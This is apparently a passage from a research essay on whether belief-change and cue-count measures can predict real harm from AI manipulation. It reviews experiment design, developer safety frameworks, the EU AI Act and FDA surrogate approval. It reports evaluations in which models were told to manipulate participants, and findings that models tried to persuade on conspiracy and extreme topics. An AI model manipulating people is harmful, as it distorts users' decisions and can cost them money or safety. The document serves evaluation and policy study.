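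Each condition also needs many people. Suppose 20% of the control group make a payment, and the true effect on that share varies across conditions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Measuring these effects with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1,400 people in each condition and another 1,400 in its control group. Thirty conditions would take about 85,000 people, more than took part in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' three experiments on political persuasion.

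Every condition needs live conversations with people. Replaying earlier users' messages to a new model would be cheaper, but *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that people change what they write when the model changes, so a comparison on fixed messages may not predict the result of a live one.

Schultzberg's correction assumes that the sampling errors in the two effects are unrelated, but measuring belief and payment in the same people would link them. In his simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors made a true R² of 0.60 look like 0.86. Sigerson and colleagues solve this by splitting each experiment at random. Researchers could estimate the effect on belief from one half of the participants and the effect on payment from the other.

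With enough pairs, the threshold formula would show what a belief score can decide. Suppose that, across earlier conditions, chatbots raised belief in an investment by 8 points on average (standard deviation 5) and the share of people who paid by 3 percentage points (standard deviation 3). The true R² is 0.6, and the belief effect of a new chatbot has a standard error of 1 point. The slope is then 0.447, and the outcome scatters around the prediction by 1.95 points. With a 10% risk of error, evaluators could reach two kinds of verdict:

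- **The chatbot increases payments:** belief must rise by at least 8 + (1.28 × 1.95 − 3) / 0.447 = 6.9 points.
- **The chatbot increases payments by no more than 1 percentage point:** belief must fall by at least 2.1 points, because 8 + (1 − 1.28 × 1.95 − 3) / 0.447 = −2.1.

Evaluators can therefore use the same measure to flag an average chatbot for possible harm, but not to rule out harm from one that leaves belief unchanged. Ruling it out would require an R² of about 0.76.

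### Outcomes close to harm

Researchers can't let participants lose their savings, but they can measure outcomes closer to real harm than a donation from a study bonus. The table lists some possibilities.

| Outcome | How researchers could limit the damage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying from money the participant received weeks earlier | Cap the amount and repay it afterwards | Losses that would change someone's life |
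| Starting a transfer from one's own account | Cancel it before the money leaves | Whether a bank or relative would have stopped it |
| Choosing a savings account with hidden fees over an identical free one | Use small balances and refund the fees | Harm unrelated to money |
| Wanting the money back after learning the chatbot's aim | Refund everyone, whatever they answer | People who never regret a bad decision |

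The savings accounts differ only in their fees, so anyone who picks the expensive one is worse off, and researchers don't have to judge whether the choice was reasonable. Asking people about regret helps separate manipulation from persuasion that they endorse once they know what happened, though some may say they regret a payment only because they feel foolish.

### Where the pairs could come from

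**Staged follow-up** would start with cheap tests and move to more realistic ones. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) propose this for medical AI in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. They note that researchers can check some assumptions using conversations alone, while others require data on what people do. In a study they reanalysed, AI models identified the correct condition in 95% of cases that doctors had written up. Accuracy fell to 83% with patients' own wording and to 64% in longer conversations. Members of the public who used the models and decided for themselves were correct 34% of the time. Better test conversations could have revealed about half of the drop, but only a study of real users could reveal the rest.

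A manipulation evaluator could similarly start with transcripts, then measure beliefs, then payments. But if only the most alarming chatbots reached the later stages, the resulting pairs of measurements would be a biased sample. Schultzberg shows that when a company's records contain only changes that passed an earlier screen, the correction can make a true R² of 0.6 look like 1. Evaluators should therefore also follow up a random sample of the chatbots that looked harmless.

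**Field trials of benign persuasion** could measure actions that take effort or money without trying to hurt anyone. The booster research in California took this form, comparing effects on intentions with effects on vaccinations. Researchers could run similar trials in which chatbots encourage people to save for retirement, take prescribed medicine or stop smoking, and check records to see who does.

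Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that before researchers use a safe task to predict results on a very different dangerous one, they should check that it predicts results on similar tasks, with an R² above 0.25 in data not used to build the prediction. This threshold is low, given how few decisions Schultzberg's rule could settle at an R² of 0.3. A measure that fell below it would be hard to trust for scams, and even one that met it might not predict them, because banks, relatives and the victim's own suspicions hinder a fraudster but not a pension reminder.

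**Randomised changes to safeguards** could provide data on outcomes from ordinary use. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer filters for low-quality content. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, mainly because they saw more clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After two years, the group was less active than other users, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so a one-month experiment would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

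A chatbot developer could introduce a new safeguard to users in random order and compare those who have it with those still waiting. This would be easier to defend than removing a safeguard already known to protect people. Each safeguard would give one pair of effects, such as those on the rate of manipulative cues and on reported financial losses. Large developers have enough users to detect rare harms this way, but most of those harms happen outside the chatbot, so researchers would need surveys or, with users' consent, bank and health records to measure them.

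**Incident data**, such as fraud reports and complaints, cover severe harms that no experiment could ethically cause. They rarely show how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm, so they can't provide a trial-level R². Researchers could still match each conversation that led to a confirmed loss with similar ones that did not, and have people who don't know the outcomes count the cues in both groups. If cues appeared in 60 of 100 conversations that led to a loss and 55 of 100 that did not, a cue count would barely distinguish the two groups. Reading the 40 conversations that led to a loss without any cues might show which tactics the list had left out. Victims who never realise that a chatbot misled them would be missing from the data.

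## What developers and regulators may conclude from intermediate measures

Nobody has yet shown that a measure of AI manipulation predicts harm, but developers already use such measures when they decide whether to release a model. Google DeepMind has published the most detail about how it does this.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Under the company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and expects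 that it may change substantially.

The definition combines a surrogate with a target outcome. Evaluators can measure changes in belief, but they have to infer the severe harm.

The company sets an alert threshold below the level so that it doesn't discover too late that a model has reached the level. If a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the level and plan a response. They may add safeguards, or raise the threshold if they think the model is still far from dangerous. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk.

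Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied these rules. In an experiment with 610 British participants, some people talked with a model that was told to argue for a position and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Others read flip cards. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flip cards on most measures, but not detectably more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that the model had not reached the level.

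In a separate count, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. The company gave more weight to the experiment because the level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model, and because it saw no sign that the additional cues changed more minds. That choice was reasonable, since cue counts predict belief change poorly.

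The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro can show that the new model is safe only if the old one was, and nobody had measured how much harm the old one caused. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a real increase of about seven percentage points. Even if 421 people, the full number in the AI condition, had talked with each model, chance could produce a difference that large on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Outsiders also cannot judge how far the results were from the alert threshold, because the company's account of the manipulation tests gives no figure for it.

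The same safety report shows what stronger evidence could look like, because its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons had a second stage and its manipulation tests had nothing comparable. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it over the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic, each simulating a complete attack, and it finished none of them. For biological weapons, the company considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from AI or from the internet alone, saying that model evaluations are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

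Manipulation has since taken up more of Google DeepMind's published safety work. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 11 pages assessing the model against the manipulation level, compared with about five for weapons and two for cyberattacks.

### Other developers

OpenAI once had a similar category and dropped it. Its original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, rated models on persuasion and allowed OpenAI to release only those rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium". Overall, the model's texts and conversations did not change opinions more than human-written material, but they did in three of 12 comparisons.

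In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, since most influence works gradually and other people can respond to it. Google DeepMind's framework recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The two companies see the danger in similar ways but respond differently. OpenAI's investigations cover real misuse, which is closer to harm than a belief score is, but they begin only after release.

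Other developers also disagree about how to treat manipulation. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to support commitments. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the capabilities it assesses.

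Assessing a risk is also different from reducing it. When Axios asked what Google was doing to limit harmful manipulation, a representative replied that the company was tracking the capability and had developed new evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

### The legal target in Europe

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. The main ban on manipulation applies only when a practice meets several conditions, and an experiment that measures belief addresses few of them.

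| What the ban requires | What a belief experiment shows |
|---|---|
| The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Nothing, unless evaluators also examine the transcripts |
| The techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision | A change of mind, which good arguments can also produce |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A difference in opinion from a control group, but no decision |
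| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Nothing directly |

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Article 5 covers harm that is "reasonably likely", so regulators don't have to wait for someone to be hurt. A surrogate could therefore support a case, but only with evidence that connects it to harm, because a rise in belief by itself shows only that the chatbot is persuasive.

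Google DeepMind's researchers told the model to manipulate people, so experiments like theirs test what a malicious user could do with a model, which is different from what Article 5 bans. The article applies to systems that companies sell or people use, and a model doesn't violate it merely because someone could instruct the model to manipulate.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, is closer than Article 5 to what these experiments measure. Companies that follow its safety chapter must assess four systemic risks, including harmful manipulation, which it describes as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A distorted belief is therefore part of the harm under the code, whereas under Article 5 it is at most a step towards harm. But an average shift in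 belief among paid participants is weak evidence of what a model could do to a large population.

The code also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results should hold outside the test. Developers will find this requirement the hardest to meet when they evaluate manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues, who measured only low-level harm, argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. That is a good reason to study small effects, but the argument depends on those effects being harmful. If a million people each become slightly more favourable to a policy, they have not necessarily been harmed.

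### Provisional approval of drugs

American drug law uses almost the same words as Article 5. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run trials to check whether patients do benefit. If the trials don't confirm the benefit, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

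In 2008, for example, the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a shorter delay and no improvement in survival, and the drug had serious side effects. The FDA revoked the approval for breast cancer in 2011.

Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, note that many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval. One study they cite, a 2024 review by Liu and colleagues, examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer treatments that were more than five years old. Manufacturers had withdrawn ten, and 29 had received full approval. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20, so at least nine treatments received full approval without a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better.

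Accelerated approval gave some patients effective drugs years earlier, as happened with HIV, so this record doesn't show that it was a mistake. But the record does show how often drugs approved on surrogates that experts considered reasonable turn out to have no proven benefit, and how slowly regulators may correct the error. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

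A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer release a model based on belief scores if it had already begun a study of outcomes closer to harm. The developer would commit to a date for the results and say in advance which findings would lead it to restrict the model. Google DeepMind's framework provides for monitoring after release and updating risk assessments in response to incidents. This is useful but weaker than a confirmatory trial, because incidents rarely come with a comparison group.

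The analogy has an important limit. Accelerated approval uses a surrogate as evidence of benefit, but a developer who releases a model because it barely changed people's beliefs is using a surrogate as evidence that the model is harmless. Medicine gives little support for this second use, since surrogates are especially poor at revealing a treatment's harms. Seriously ill patients may also accept an uncertain drug because they have few alternatives, while most people could wait a few months for a new chatbot.

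### Reporting the substitution

Developers could make their claims easier to judge by adopting medicine's reporting rules. CONSORT-Surrogate, the checklist by Manyara and colleagues, has 11 items for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. It followed calls for researchers to state that they are using a surrogate, explain why, and discuss its limitations. It also shows how to specify a surrogate precisely, and the table applies the same format to the Gemini 3 Pro experiment.

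| Detail | A blood pressure trial | The Gemini 3 Pro experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Opinion on an assigned topic |
| Measurement | Daytime systolic pressure from a portable monitor | A score that participants give themselves |
| Metric | Change from the start | Change from before to after the conversation |
| Summary | Average | Odds ratio compared with flip cards |
| Time | Two months after random assignment | After the conversation |
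| Target outcome | Stroke, heart disease, heart failure and death | Severe economic, physical, psychological or societal harm |

The last column clearly shows how far the surrogate is from the target outcome. A safety report could state this in its summary, for example: "We measured belief scores instead of financial and physical harm, and no published study has shown that these scores predict either."

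Manyara and colleagues also encourage researchers to collect data on the target outcome, even in trials too small to support conclusions about it, because later analyses can use the data to validate the surrogate. A manipulation study could likewise contact participants a month later and ask whether they had spent money or changed a treatment because of the conversation. One developer's study would probably find too few cases to be informative, but 30 studies that asked the same questions might together find enough.

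Another item covers whether researchers told participants that the trial used a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol. In a manipulation study, telling participants beforehand might put them on guard, but researchers could tell them afterwards.

The checklist doesn't specify which validation methods are good enough, so developers could follow every item and still rely on a useless surrogate.

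### The case for acting early and the case against

People who favour acting on unvalidated measures argue that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished validating the measure. If the model is dangerous, the public is at risk during the delay. An imperfect warning may also justify a modest precaution.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade when asked, not whether they succeed. In August 2025, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, tried almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories, and less often on clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI considers this troubling because models can be as persuasive as people and cost little to run, so a terrorist group could use them to radicalise vulnerable people on a large scale.

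A model's attempts at terrorist recruitment are a strong reason to make it refuse such requests, even without evidence that the attempts succeed. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a recruitment message, so little is lost if models refuse to write one. Attempts to persuade people about controversial policies are a weaker reason for refusal, because students, campaigners and people testing their own views have good uses for those arguments.

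Critics of unvalidated measures worry about false alarms and false reassurance. For example, a limit on belief change would also restrict a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories, because it causes large shifts in belief. False reassurance may be worse, because a model that passes a test attracts less scrutiny. Doctors were falsely reassured when encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats in patients who had had heart attacks, but a trial later found that the drugs increased deaths.

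Both sides can be right, because the evidence a decision requires depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, A the cost of acting against a harmless model, and B the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and not acting has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is therefore better when:

p > A / (A + B)

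The costs below are invented, and for simplicity each action is assumed to prevent the harm completely.

| Decision | A | B | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor conversations for signs of manipulation | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Delay release for a larger human study | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Block the release | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Penalise the developer for breaking the law | 150 | 50 | 75% |

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a belief test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. The test flags 40 dangerous models and 380 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 9.5% chance (40/420) of being dangerous. That chance justifies monitoring and a larger study, but not blocking the release.

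Suppose the larger study measures payments people make with their own money, and flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 420 models that failed the first test, it would flag 32 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. A model that fails both tests would therefore have a 63% chance of being dangerous. That is high enough to justify blocking the model, but too low to meet the standard for a penalty.

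The calculation depends on how often the belief test flags dangerous and harmless models, and nobody knows those rates. If it flagged 40% of each, a flagged model would have the same 5% chance of being dangerous as any other. Monitoring would still be worthwhile at 5%, but the developer could have concluded that without running the test. On low-burden precautions, the best answer to the critics is that they may be justified even if the measure turns out to be worthless.

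With the original rates, where the belief test misses a fifth of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, just low enough to do without monitoring. If the test misses half of them instead, the chance is 4.2%, and dropping the monitoring would be a mistake. A developer therefore needs to know how often the test misses dangerous models before relaxing a precaution because of a good score, but can be less certain when adding a cheap precaution because of a bad one.

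The threshold for blocking a release also depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If this made a missed danger ten times as harmful, the threshold would fall from 29% to about 4%, and the 9.5% chance of danger after a failed belief test would be enough to justify keeping the weights private.
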